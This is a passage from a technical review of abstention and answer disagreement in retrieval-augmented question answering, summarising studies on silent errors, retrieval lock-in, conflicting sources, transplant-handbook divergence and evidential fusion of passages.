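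Setiawan presents the two-pass policies as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them. The experiment used a single altered passage, so it does not cover documents that contradict one another.

### A router that had almost nothing to gain

Lee and colleagues tested two uses of a fine-tuned model's confidence in its closed-book answers, and both failed. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the answer. They committed the success criteria to version control before each experiment, but did not record them in an external registry.

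The first was a way of choosing questions for further training. The system selected questions where the two answers differed, the answer from documents stayed close to its passage, and the model had little confidence in its answer from memory. It then trained the model on 32 of these questions to give from memory the answer it would give with the documents. The answers from documents may be wrong, unlike the teacher's answers in query by committee.

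In the main experiment, none of the four model families did reliably better with this selection than with 32 random questions, and only Qwen did reliably better than with no further training. In later tests on three models, removing confidence from the selection never caused a detectable loss. With confidence removed, Gemma beat both random selection and no further training, whereas with the full combination it had beaten neither. With Qwen, selecting by disagreement alone beat random selection, which the full combination had not done. This is weak evidence for preferring disagreement, because the effects in the main experiment were all below 0.01 on a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1.

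The other use was a router, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, which chose between the two answers or abstained. It scored the answer from documents by its similarity to the retrieved passages and the answer from memory by its confidence. It converted both scores to percentile ranks, then subtracted a penalty fixed for the whole collection from the memory score. It chose the answer with the higher score, but abstained if that score was below 0.3 or if the two answers were in *conflict*, meaning that both ranks were above 0.7 and the scores after the penalty were within 0.15 of each other.

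This conflict rule compares the answers' scores, not their content, so it would count two identical answers with similar scores as a conflict but miss two contradictory answers with very different scores. It caused only ten abstentions on a collection of scientific documents and none on a collection of encyclopedia articles. It could not have applied to the encyclopedia collection, because a penalty of 0.49 limited the memory score to at most 0.51, which is more than 0.15 below any document score above 0.7. Nearly all the router's abstentions came from low scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about abstaining on disagreement.

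On the scientific collection, the router answered 80.9% of questions and got 72.5% of those right. It would have got 51.1% of the declined questions right, so it tended to decline the harder ones. But a system that always used the answer from documents would have answered every question and got 80.6% right. The router met two of its four criteria and failed the two that required it to beat simpler alternatives. Correcting a faulty prompt that had made some answers far too long did not change this result.

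Lee and colleagues warn against treating the two failures as separate evidence that confidence is useless. The router had little chance of succeeding with any signal, because across the four models the answer from memory was right and the answer from documents wrong on only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions. Even a perfect choice between them would have added at most half a percentage point to accuracy. The training result is evidence against confidence on Gemma, but they do not extend that explanation to the other models.

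They also limit their conclusions to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and to confidence based on word probabilities. They did not test repeated sampling or separately trained estimators like those in SABER. Fine-tuning barely improved the models' answers from memory, and the way the questions were written gave retrieval an advantage it would not have on questions requiring several documents.

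A closed-book branch should be most useful when retrieval fails, and Lee and colleagues checked some of those cases separately. For 183 questions about the scientific documents, the right passage was not among the top four search results. The answer from documents was right on 22.4% of these questions. The router answered 53% of them and got 26.8% of those right, a small gain in accuracy for a large loss of coverage. In every group where retrieval had struggled, answers from memory were right on at most 8.4% of the questions, so they rarely supplied what the search had missed.

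## Error analyses of cases where retrieval missed the evidence

A failed search is hardest to notice when every run gives the same wrong answer. On Julka's question about the Osireion, for example, all five samples named Ramesses II instead of Seti I. The system used graph search and followed links to Ramesses II, who completed Seti I's temple.

Julka scored this answer in three ways. The first score measures disagreement among the samples, which was zero. The second measures how well the graph connects the entities in the question to the answer, and the answer scored as fairly safe because links to Ramesses II existed. The third score, the only one that gave any warning, came from an entailment model that compared the answer with each retrieved passage and classified every passage as contradicting it.

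Retrieval-state lock-in has two variants. In *absence* lock-in, the search returns nothing usable and the model answers from memory every time. In *presence* lock-in, as with the Osireion, the search keeps returning coherent material about the wrong thing. Either can produce a silent error. Julka counts an error as silent only if all five answers are grouped as equivalent and a second measure, based on the answers' vectors, is at its minimum.

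Silent errors can have causes other than lock-in. A model can misread good passages the same way five times, or the benchmark's answer may be open to dispute. The share of errors that are silent is therefore an upper bound on the share caused by lock-in.

### How many errors were silent

The experiment compared dense search with a graph search that falls back on dense search when it can't match the question to the graph. Both searched the same documents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers per question. The questions came from six fixed samples. PubMedQA has yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, RealMedQA has clinical questions, and the other four samples have questions that require several steps of reasoning over Wikipedia. Two of those four come from HotpotQA, one with a small set of passages for each question and the other, called FullWiki, with a collection shared by all the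 questions.

| Sample | Questions | Silent errors, dense search | Silent errors, graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 | 84% of 25 errors | 67% of 27 |
| RealMedQA | 230 | 9% of 11 | 8% of 12 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 59% of 78 | 46% of 94 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 250 | 45% of 58 | 18% of 73 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 250 | 79% of 61 | 55% of 76 |
| MuSiQue | 100 | 51% of 47 | 42% of 57 |
| All | 1,180 | 59% of 280 | 42% of 339 |

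A system that abstained only when these samples disagreed could thus have caught at most 41% of the errors with dense search and 58% with graph search. A more lenient rule that answered whenever at least four of the five samples agreed would have caught fewer, giving 84% of the wrong answers from dense search and 69% of those from graph search.

Five samples can match by chance. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 70% of the time, all five samples will be that answer about 17% of the time. Julka therefore drew 20 samples for each of 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, using dense search, and 68% of the errors were still silent. At the same 70% rate, all 20 samples would match on fewer than one in a thousand questions, so most of these silent errors must come from answers the model gives nearly every time.

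Dense search probably produced more silent errors because its results varied less. On FullWiki, the passages retrieved for two samples of the same question had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.83 with dense search and 0.52 with graph search. But on PubMedQA both methods retrieved almost the same text every time, and dense search still had the higher rate of silent errors. With so few errors on that dataset, the difference could be chance.

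A separate run on FullWiki provides measurements for individual questions. The graph search started from nearly the same entities in all five samples (overlap 0.99), but the passages it retrieved overlapped less (0.65). Among the 74 wrong answers, those with more passage overlap tended to have less varied answers (correlation −0.24). This fits lock-in but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

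### What the search had returned

Of the 141 silent errors with graph search under the normal settings, 89 have a record of what the search did, and in all 89 it had returned some material. The other 52 have no record, so at least 63% of the silent errors occurred after the search had returned material.

In one case Julka documents, the question asked for the paternal grandfather of Uskhal Khan. The system followed the link to his father, Toghon Temür, stopped there, and gave the father's name in every sample. The published examples were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such cases are.

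To study empty results, Julka ran a stress test that switched off the fallback to dense search and several other components. Accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 94.6% to 67.0%. Of the 66 wrong answers, 48 were silent, and the search had returned nothing usable for any of them. The AUROC of answer disagreement fell from 0.81 to 0.23, far below chance, because the model was more consistent when it answered wrongly from memory than when it answered correctly. On questions where the search had found something, the AUROC was still 0.79.

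Choosing passages more randomly did not help. On 100 of the clinical questions, Julka added randomness to the last step of the search, which picks ten passages from a longer list. The average overlap between samples dropped from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. In all 24 cases, the search had returned no passages to choose from. A branch would have needed a different query or retriever to find anything. Even with 20 samples, all 24 wrong answers remained unanimous.

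The search log records empty results, so an operator can detect them without comparing answers. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be right also worked well in the clinical stress test, with an AUROC of 0.89. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA under the normal settings, the same method had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. In that test, every silent error with a record followed a search that had found something.

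### What abstaining achieved

Julka also tested abstention directly with graph search. The table shows selective accuracy when the system declines the fifth of questions with either the most varied answers or the worst evidence scores.

| Sample | Accuracy with no abstention | Declining the most varied answers | Declining the worst evidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 73.0% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
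| RealMedQA | 94.6% | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 66.5% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| MuSiQue | 39.4% | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| RealMedQA, stress test | 67.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, stress test | 40.8% | 36.7% | 33.2% |

Under normal settings, disagreement was a better signal than the evidence score on five of the six samples, despite the silent errors. It still flagged many of the other errors, and the evidence score was often uninformative. On the clinical questions, for instance, the entailment model found no passage that supported or contradicted the answer in 74% of cases.

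In the stress test, disagreement slightly worsened results on both samples. The evidence score helped on the clinical questions, mostly because an answer with no passages gets a neutral score by default, which is worse than the score of a well-supported answer. Where the search had found passages, the evidence score had an AUROC of only 0.56. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it ranked errors poorly, partly because passages about the wrong subject can support the wrong answer.

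### A rule with three checks

Across 803 answers, the correlation between the disagreement score and the evidence score was 0.03. Julka takes this to mean that the two scores carry different information, so a system should consult both. This is weak support, because a random score would also have almost no correlation with disagreement. The evidence score's AUROC averaged 0.57 over the six samples, compared with 0.69 for disagreement.

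Answers that varied little across samples provide better support for the evidence check. Excluding answers with a neutral evidence score, 31% of these answers were wrong when the passages contradicted them on balance, compared with 20% when the passages supported them. The check therefore helps identify wrong answers even when the samples agree, although more than two-thirds of the contradicted answers were still right.

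Julka combines the scores into a rule that accepts an answer only if it passes three checks:

- Its samples vary less than those for the typical question in the same dataset.
- The retrieved passages do not contradict it on balance. A neutral result passes.
- The graph contains good enough links from the question to the answer.

The rule accepted 86 of 1,117 answers, a coverage of 7.7%, and 79 of the 86 were right. That is a selective accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 69.7% when the system accepts everything.

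Part of the improvement comes from which questions the rule selected. Of the 86 answers it accepted, 48 came from the clinical sample, where the system was right 94.6% of the time even without the rule. Picking the same number of answers at random from each sample would have given an accuracy of about 81%. The clinical sample is also where Julka tuned the graph score. On the other five samples, the rule accepted 38 answers and 31 of them (81.6%) were right, compared with about 64% for random picks in the same proportions.

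Accepting the 86 answers with the least disagreement, without the other two checks, gave 70 right answers (81.4%). Adding those checks raised the number to 79 out of 86 accepted answers.

If the three checks were used as an abstention rule, they would withhold 90% of the system's right answers. Julka doesn't recommend this use, and suggests sending answers that don't pass the checks through the system's ordinary handling or to a human reviewer. The rule also can't accept a plain yes or no, because such an answer names no entity to look up for the graph score, so it accepted none of the PubMedQA answers.

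Of the 141 silent errors, 134 failed the evidence check or the graph check. The graph check failed 127 of them (90%), but the published counts imply that it also failed at least 61% of the right answers, so the two checks don't solve the problem.

Some wrong answers pass every check. When asked which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, the system answered Estonia in every sample, but the benchmark's answer is Belarus. Estonia had good links in the graph, and the entailment model classified the passages as supporting it. Julka proposes checking whether the link leading to an answer is the relation the question asks about, since taking part in a tournament is not the same as skipping it, but this check has not been tested.

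The study is a preprint and uses one model and one graph system. GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers against the reference answers. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with 92% to 99% of those grades on the samples with free-text answers, and the main contrasts held. No human expert reviewed the clinical answers.

The collections were also small, which makes retrieval easier than in practice. In a separate test on 143 questions, dense search placed the right passage in its top ten for only 55% of questions when it searched the full collection of 2,489 passages, compared with a guaranteed 100% when it had only ten candidates. Retrieval misses are therefore likely to be more common in larger collections, though this test did not measure how many of them would produce silent errors.

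### Comparing the answers of two retrievers

The silent-error rates come from repeated samples with the same retriever, so they don't measure how often branches with different retrievers would agree on a wrong answer. R2C should be less prone to lock-in because it changes a search step in each branch, but Julka didn't test it.

The study ran two retrievers on the same questions and compared how often each was right, but it did not compare their answers with each other. On the Osireion question, dense search led to the same wrong pharaoh, so comparing the answers would not have revealed the error.

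The accuracy comparison still allows a rough estimate of how many errors disagreement would catch. If one retriever leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, the two answers must differ. The system got 280 questions wrong with dense search but got 56 of those right with graph search, so abstaining whenever the answers differed would have caught at least 20% of the errors. It would also have withheld at least 84 of the 775 right answers from dense search, because graph search led to wrong answers on those questions.

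On 2WikiMultiHopQA, graph search led to the right answer on 26 of the 61 questions that the system got wrong with dense search, but on HotpotQA it did so on only 7 of 78. The system got many of the remaining questions wrong with both retrievers. Comparing the two answers would also detect some of those errors if the wrong answers differed.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 56 errors were silent with dense search alone. That number matters most because more sampling would not have revealed those errors. Julka has released the individual answers, so other researchers could count them, along with how often the two retrievers led to the same wrong answer.

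Julka suggests creating more useful branches by hiding the entity that dominated the first search and running the question again. If the answer changes, it depended on that entity. For the Osireion, this would mean searching without Ramesses II. Which entity to hide and how many alternatives to try are open questions.

### When each branch finds half the evidence

Of the 1,037 questions answered with both retrievers, 140 were answered correctly with only one of them. A system that abstains when the branches disagree would decline all 140, even though one branch had led to a right answer. It can also decline questions that the branches could answer only together.

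*SPARC-RAG* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, "Where is Anticimex's parent company headquartered?" With one branch, the system found material about Anticimex but nothing about EQT, the parent company, so it could not answer. With two branches, one identified EQT as the parent company and the other found where EQT is headquartered. The branches proposed different answers because each had only half of the evidence. The system combined their findings and answered correctly.

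Voting would not have settled the disagreement, since each answer had one vote. Repeating either branch would probably have produced the same answer again. The disagreement was a sign that each branch had incomplete evidence, but the evidence was complete once the system combined the two halves.

SPARC-RAG is built to make branches complement one another. In each round, a language model is instructed to write several search queries at once that look in different directions. Each branch retrieves six passages, condenses the relevant parts into a short note, writes an answer and judges whether that answer is good enough. The system then picks the branch with the best-supported answer and adds useful material from the other notes to that branch's note. If the chosen branch judged its answer good enough, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts another round from the combined note.

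Yang and colleagues compared SPARC-RAG with a simple vote, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered several times from the same passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model got 35.6% of questions right both with a single answer and with the vote, while SPARC-RAG, before any special training, got 56.2% right. On MuSiQue, the figures were 11.4% with a single answer, 11.0% with the vote and 17.8% with SPARC-RAG. SPARC-RAG also searched in six rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining branches. But on both datasets, SPARC-RAG found a larger share of the needed passages as it went from one branch to two and then four.

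Yang and colleagues trained the query writer by rewarding sets of queries that together found more of the needed passages. On Natural Questions, this further reduced the overlap between the branches' passages, by 27.4%. Among the questions in that dataset that needed a second round of searching, the share of needed passages found rose from 18.7% to 54.8%. Low overlap in a system like this can mean that the queries are working as intended, so it would be a poor sign of uncertainty.

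The experiments did not test abstention, since SPARC-RAG never abstains. If it runs out of rounds, it returns the best answer it has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that combining branches does not guarantee a correct answer when the evidence is missing or misleading.

A system that can abstain could borrow the combining step when its branches disagree, pooling their passages and answering once more, then declining only if the pooled passages still don't support an answer. In the Anticimex case, this would let the system answer the question instead of abstaining. The approach depends on the model recognising when evidence is insufficient, which was a weakness here. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model accepted wrong intermediate answers more often than the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the models on when to stop reduced these mistakes by 11 to 15 percentage points for the larger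 model and 3 to 8 for the smaller.

### When another search replaces a refusal with a wrong answer

Searching further helps if the collection contains the answer, but can make a wrong answer more likely if it doesn't. *DeclineCraft* tests this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The system searches a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. That copy contains the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 ask about things the wiki documented only later.

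One of the 300 questions is how many armour points a horse gets from copper horse armour. The correct answer is 4, but the old wiki describes only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered 0, stating that copper horse armour was not a recognised item. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, made up a figure of 8.

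The benchmark counts Qwen's reply as a failure because an item missing from an old wiki may exist now. If every branch retrieves the same outdated pages and answers that the item does not exist, their agreement looks like confidence.

The rates of correct abstention given earlier come from 27 models, 13 of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In the repeated search, a model could trigger up to two more rounds if it judged its passages insufficient.

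| Retrieval | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Repeated search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first search helped with both kinds of question. Over the benchmark's 1,000 questions, further searching added the equivalent of about 6 right answers but lost about 30 correct abstentions, almost a fifth of the total. The drop in correct abstentions was statistically significant in 30 of the 40 configurations, and none showed a significant rise.

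A search can make an unanswerable question look answerable because the retriever returns the best matches it has, even if none is good. For a question about a new item, those matches describe older items with similar names or uses. They often contain the kind of fact needed, such as a number of armour points. Each further search adds more near matches that the model could mistake for the answer.

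GPT-OSS 120B made this mistake on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After one search, it correctly replied that it lacked the information. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes, a different creature, and used that to answer.

Other tests in *DeclineCraft* fit this explanation. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the average rate of correct abstention. Rewording the query and reranking the results lowered the rate for all 12 models tested. Each question begins with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game, which causes the system to retrieve passages about those parts. Removing the scenario raised correct abstention for all ten models tested.

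The experiments do not prove that the extra passages caused the drop with repeated search. After each search, the model also had to judge whether it had enough information to answer, and being asked this may itself have made models more inclined to answer. All the questions are about one game. Language models wrote them and graded the replies, although the abstention grades matched the majority of three human raters on 96% of a sample of 70.

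Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining after one search. Some models trained to abstain were better, but they also declined many questions they could have answered. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

*DeclineCraft* did not compare branches, but its Sulfur Cube case shows why disagreement between them can be hard to interpret. Suppose one branch searches once and abstains, while another searches further and answers. The second branch may have found the missing evidence, as happens with answerable questions, or it may have found a passage about Magma Cubes. The branches disagree either way, so the system has to check whether the new passage is about the thing named in the question before deciding whether to answer.

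## Studies of disagreement that comes from the sources themselves

Branches can disagree because their sources give different answers, even when each branch has found a relevant passage and read it correctly. When a system is asked how many people have visited the International Space Station, one branch may find a page from 2022 and answer 258, while another finds a page from 2024 and answers 279.

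*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found that Google Search returned conflicting passages for about 25% of its questions, although all the questions were unambiguous. The passages for these questions gave 2.47 different answers on average, and at least half of the passages supported one answer for only 29% of the questions with conflicts. If each branch read one passage, a system that required a majority share of at least 0.5 would decline the other 71%, or about 18% of all the questions.

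### Causes of conflict and how a system should respond

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sort conflicts by cause and define a suitable response to each.

| Why the sources differ | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| They describe different cases | The biggest airport is in Saudi Arabia by area and in Atlanta by passengers | Give both answers and say when each applies |
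| Opinion or research is divided | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Summarise the opposing views neutrally |
| Some are outdated | The number of visitors to the space station | Give the newest figure |
| Some are mistaken | A page gives the date of a TV season's last episode as its release date | Ignore the mistaken page |

When the sources describe different cases, the system can also ask the user which one applies. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi or Atlanta depending on whether the user means the country or the state. Advice on organising a desk also varies, but the suggestions are compatible, so the system can combine them without asking.

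The labelling rules in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reserve abstention for cases where the retrieved documents, even taken together, cannot answer the question, and state that disagreement alone is not a reason to abstain. This makes sense for a system that can present several answers. A system that has to return a single value, for example to fill in a database field, may still need to abstain if it can't tell which source to follow.

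*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a system that treats each document as a branch. A separate language-model agent answers from each document, and the agents then debate their answers over several rounds. The system can show several answers when a name such as Michael Jordan fits more than one person, while removing answers that come from mistaken or irrelevant documents.

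To choose the right response, a system has to recognise the cause of the conflict. Cattan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning on questions where opinion was divided. It responded suitably 36.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 73.3% when it first predicted the cause, and 87.9% when the prompt included the cause chosen by human experts. But the best model in their tests correctly identified the cause, or the absence of a conflict, for only 65.3% of 458 search queries.

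Newer models do slightly better. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% on 406 of the same queries. Eleven cheaper models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Only four of the 406 queries involved a mistaken source, so the researchers took 96 queries without a conflict and planted a false answer in one source for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed only 52.1% of these conflicts to misinformation.

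It is also unclear how much a predicted cause helps. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, 87.9% were suitable with no cause in the prompt, 91.6% with a predicted cause and 95.3% with the experts' label. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, the experts' label still helped, but the predicted cause did not.

### An audit of transplant handbooks

Hospitals can give different medical guidance without any of them being wrong. A heart transplant patient who asks when it is safe to travel abroad again might be told three, six or twelve months, depending on which hospital's handbook the system retrieves. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, measured how common such differences are. They collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres and 1,115 questions, most of them from patient forums, health organisations and hospital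 websites.

Qwen3-32B answered each question separately from each relevant handbook, so every handbook served as a branch. It used all 102 handbooks for the 311 general questions, and only the handbooks for the organ in question for the organ-specific ones. It was prompted to reply "not addressed" if the handbook lacked the information. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and gave each pair one of five labels.

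| Label | Example | Share of pairs in which both handbooks gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | One handbook gives dietary advice and the other has none | – |
| Consistent | Both advise against grapefruit because of a drug interaction | 7.1% |
| Complementary | One lists side effects and the other also explains how to manage them | 75.4% |
| Divergent | One recommends exercise after 6 weeks and the other after 8 to 12 | 12.9% |
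| Contradictory | One allows living donors with an incompatible blood type and the other does not | Under 0.1% |

Of the 5.73 million pairs, 78.9% were absent because at least one handbook did not address the question. The shares in the table cover the other 1.2 million and add up to about 95%. The model could still label these pairs absent, which may account for the remaining 5% or so.

Direct contradictions and answers with the same content were both very rare. The two-way entailment test would probably treat most pairs of complementary answers as different, so a system that relied on it would decline most of these questions, even though the handbooks were usually compatible.

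The share of questions with at least one divergent or contradictory pair ranged from 29.9% for pancreas transplants to 55.6% for general questions. A general question has up to 5,151 pairs, and only one has to differ for the question to count. Such differences would appear much less often in a system with two or three branches.

An earlier run with a simpler retriever and a smaller model found divergence in a smaller share of questions. In the newer run, the share of absent answers fell by 13.6 percentage points on average across the question groups, and the share of questions with any divergence rose by 15.9 points. The newer system found passages that the earlier one had missed, so it had more answers to compare, but the rate of divergence among pairs that could be compared fell by 3.1 points.

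Suppose, for example, that any two answers have a 15% chance of diverging, independently of other pairs. If three handbooks answer a question, they form three pairs, and the chance that at least one pair diverges is 39%. If five answer, they form ten pairs, and the chance is 80%. Retrieval misses can therefore hide real disagreement, because a branch that finds nothing has no answer to compare. The two runs also used different models to write and compare the answers, so retrieval may not explain the whole change.

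The boundary between complementary and divergent answers is uncertain. Two human raters agreed on the label for 146 of 200 pairs, and the model matched them on 87.7% of those, but most of its errors involved complementary pairs. Complementary pairs are about six times as common as divergent ones, so if the model wrongly labelled 5% of them as divergent, those errors would make up almost 4 of the 12.9 percentage points labelled divergent.

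Li and colleagues did not test abstention or judge which handbook was right. For the travel question, a system could ask which centre treated the patient and answer from that centre's handbook.

### Conflicting health documents in one prompt

In the audit, the model saw one source at a time, but most RAG systems put several in one prompt and leave the model to deal with any conflict. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that contradictions between sources barely changed a model's confidence. Most models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) still gave an answer in most cases when offered the option "Can't be answered", although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

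In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question comes with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The researchers varied which pages each model received and their order, and measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

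| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.67 | 15.1 points |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.81 | 5.7 points |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.48 | 45.6 points |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.75 | 8.4 points |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.65 | 16.8 points |

When the models saw only the incorrect page, their confidence was slightly worse than chance at identifying errors. When they saw both pages, all six did better with the correct one first, by 2.1 to 19.3 points, although the smallest gap could be due to chance. Reversing the order changed 18.6% of answers on average. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second, and it gave each answer a probability of almost 100%.

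A system could therefore run one branch with each order and abstain if the answers differ. Han and colleagues did not test this, but their averages imply that both orders led to the right answer on about 68% of questions and to the wrong one on about 14%. The system would answer 81% of the questions and get 83% of those right, compared with 77% for a single order chosen at random.

They instead tested a score that combines the model's confidence with a second estimate:

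score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

The risk is the estimated probability that the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above 0.7. A logistic regression estimates it from the model's confidence, related measures, and vectors that represent the question and the documents. The researchers weighted both parts of the combined score equally (α = 0.5). They trained the regression on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the combined score added to selective accuracy compared with confidence alone, averaged over the six models.

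| Documents in the prompt | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect only | +7.2 | +20.4 | +33.4 |
| Incorrect, then correct | +3.6 | +10.4 | +14.4 |

The gains are large partly because confidence alone worked poorly. At about 25% coverage with only the incorrect page, 30.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct when the system used confidence alone. The combined score raised this to 63.6%, which still left more than a third of the answers wrong.

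The researchers call the regression a conflict detector, but it does not compare the documents' claims directly. The first row of the table involves only one document, so the gain there cannot come from detecting a conflict between sources. The regression may partly have learned which topics a model gets wrong. The researchers also trained a separate regression for each arrangement of documents, whereas a deployed system would not know that its only page was incorrect or that the incorrect page came first. The results show that confident errors are partly predictable, but the gains may be smaller when the system does not know what kind of evidence it has.

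### EvidentialRAG: keeping conflict as uncertainty

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) assesses each passage separately before the system writes an answer. A small language model lists the candidate answers, merges equivalent ones, and scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate. If there are M candidates and a passage's scores add up to E, a candidate with score e gets a weight of e / (E + M). The remaining M / (E + M) is undecided. An irrelevant passage has scores near zero, so almost all its weight is undecided and it has little effect on the result.

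Suppose there are two candidate answers, X and Y. One passage scores 8 for X and 0 for Y, which gives X a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided. Another passage supports Y just as strongly. The *conflict* between them is the product of their opposing weights, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The product of their undecided weights is 0.04. The remaining 0.32 is split equally between X and Y.

Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such weights, discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. This leaves only 0.11 undecided, less than for either passage alone, even though the passages contradict each other. EvidentialRAG instead moves a fraction λ (0.6 by default) of the conflict into the undecided weight, which becomes 0.04 + 0.64λ in this example. The system answers directly if the undecided weight is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and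 abstains if it is 0.65 or more.

| Rule | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Undecided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Answer directly |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Explain the disagreement |
| λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | Abstain |

The system adds passages one at a time, and their order affects the result. Suppose a third passage supports X as strongly as the first. If the passages are combined in the order X, Y, X, the undecided weight is 0.22 and the system answers X directly. In the order X, X, Y, the undecided weight is 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement.

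The researchers report a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 68.3% for refusals. They count a response as a refusal if the system either abstains or explains a disagreement without choosing an answer, so these figures do not measure abstention alone. They report an F1 score of 71.5, but the reported precision and recall give an F1 of 70.3. Averaging over their three runs cannot explain the difference, because the average F1 cannot be higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. The error does not affect the ranking, because the second-best system, Corrective RAG, which checks the retrieved passages and tries to fix poor retrieval, had an F1 of 51.5.

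On questions from the CRAG benchmark with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG. But EvidentialRAG also abstained more often, on 39.2% of these questions compared with 25.1%. If abstentions contained no such claims, the rates among the remaining responses were 57% and 60%, so most of the improvement may have come from abstaining more often.

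The tests of different thresholds are hard to interpret. Raising both thresholds reduced abstentions from 48.5% to 28.4%, as expected, but the share of responses with unsupported claims also fell, from 38.2% to 32.1%. That share should have risen, because the system was answering more of the uncertain questions.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats all passages as equally reliable. It therefore cannot prefer a newer source, and it counts copies of the same claim as separate evidence. With the example's weights, if one current page came first, followed by four copies of an outdated claim, the undecided weight would be only 0.02, and the system would give the outdated answer directly.

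## Tests of disagreement combined with other signals

Disagreement can't reveal silent errors, so a system needs another signal to catch them. Julka's three-check rule and Han and colleagues' conflict-aware score each add one, and researchers have tried several others. Most of these researchers tested the new signal alone or compared it with disagreement, so there is more evidence on how well each signal works by itself than on how well they work together.

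### Whether the passages are sufficient

A passage can support an answer without containing enough information to settle the question. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes several passes at each question about films. On four questions that asked how many or how old, the passes gave different numbers, such as 5 and 8. An evidence check accepted the facts behind each number, and those facts were true, but none showed that the list was complete. In all four cases, one pass had the right number but the system selected a different one. Disagreement between the passes was therefore a sign of possible error in these cases that the evidence check did not provide.

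A *sufficiency* test checks whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, whatever answer the model gives. Joren and colleagues use one in *Sufficient Context* (2025), which Knafou and colleagues summarise. The test uses the question and the passages, but not the right answer. A logistic regression then predicts whether the model has made something up, using the test result and the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The system abstains if the predicted risk is above a threshold.

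Combining the two signals makes sense because a model can answer correctly even when the passages are insufficient. It may have learned the answer in training, and a system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would withhold that answer. The model can also misread sufficient passages and answer incorrectly.

A disagreement score could replace the model's own estimate in such a regression. If the passages are sufficient but the branches disagree, the model is probably reading them inconsistently. If the passages are insufficient but the branches agree, the answer must come from the model's memory or from a repeated guess. The combination would still miss some errors, because a misleading passage can look sufficient, as it often did to the models in Setiawan's experiment.

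### Predicting which passages will help

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* trains a small neural network to predict how useful each passage will be to a particular question-answering model. To create the training data, the question-answering model answers each question from one retrieved passage at a time. The passage's *utility* is the average of the answer's correctness (0 or 1) and an entailment model's score for how strongly the passage supports the answer (0 to 1).

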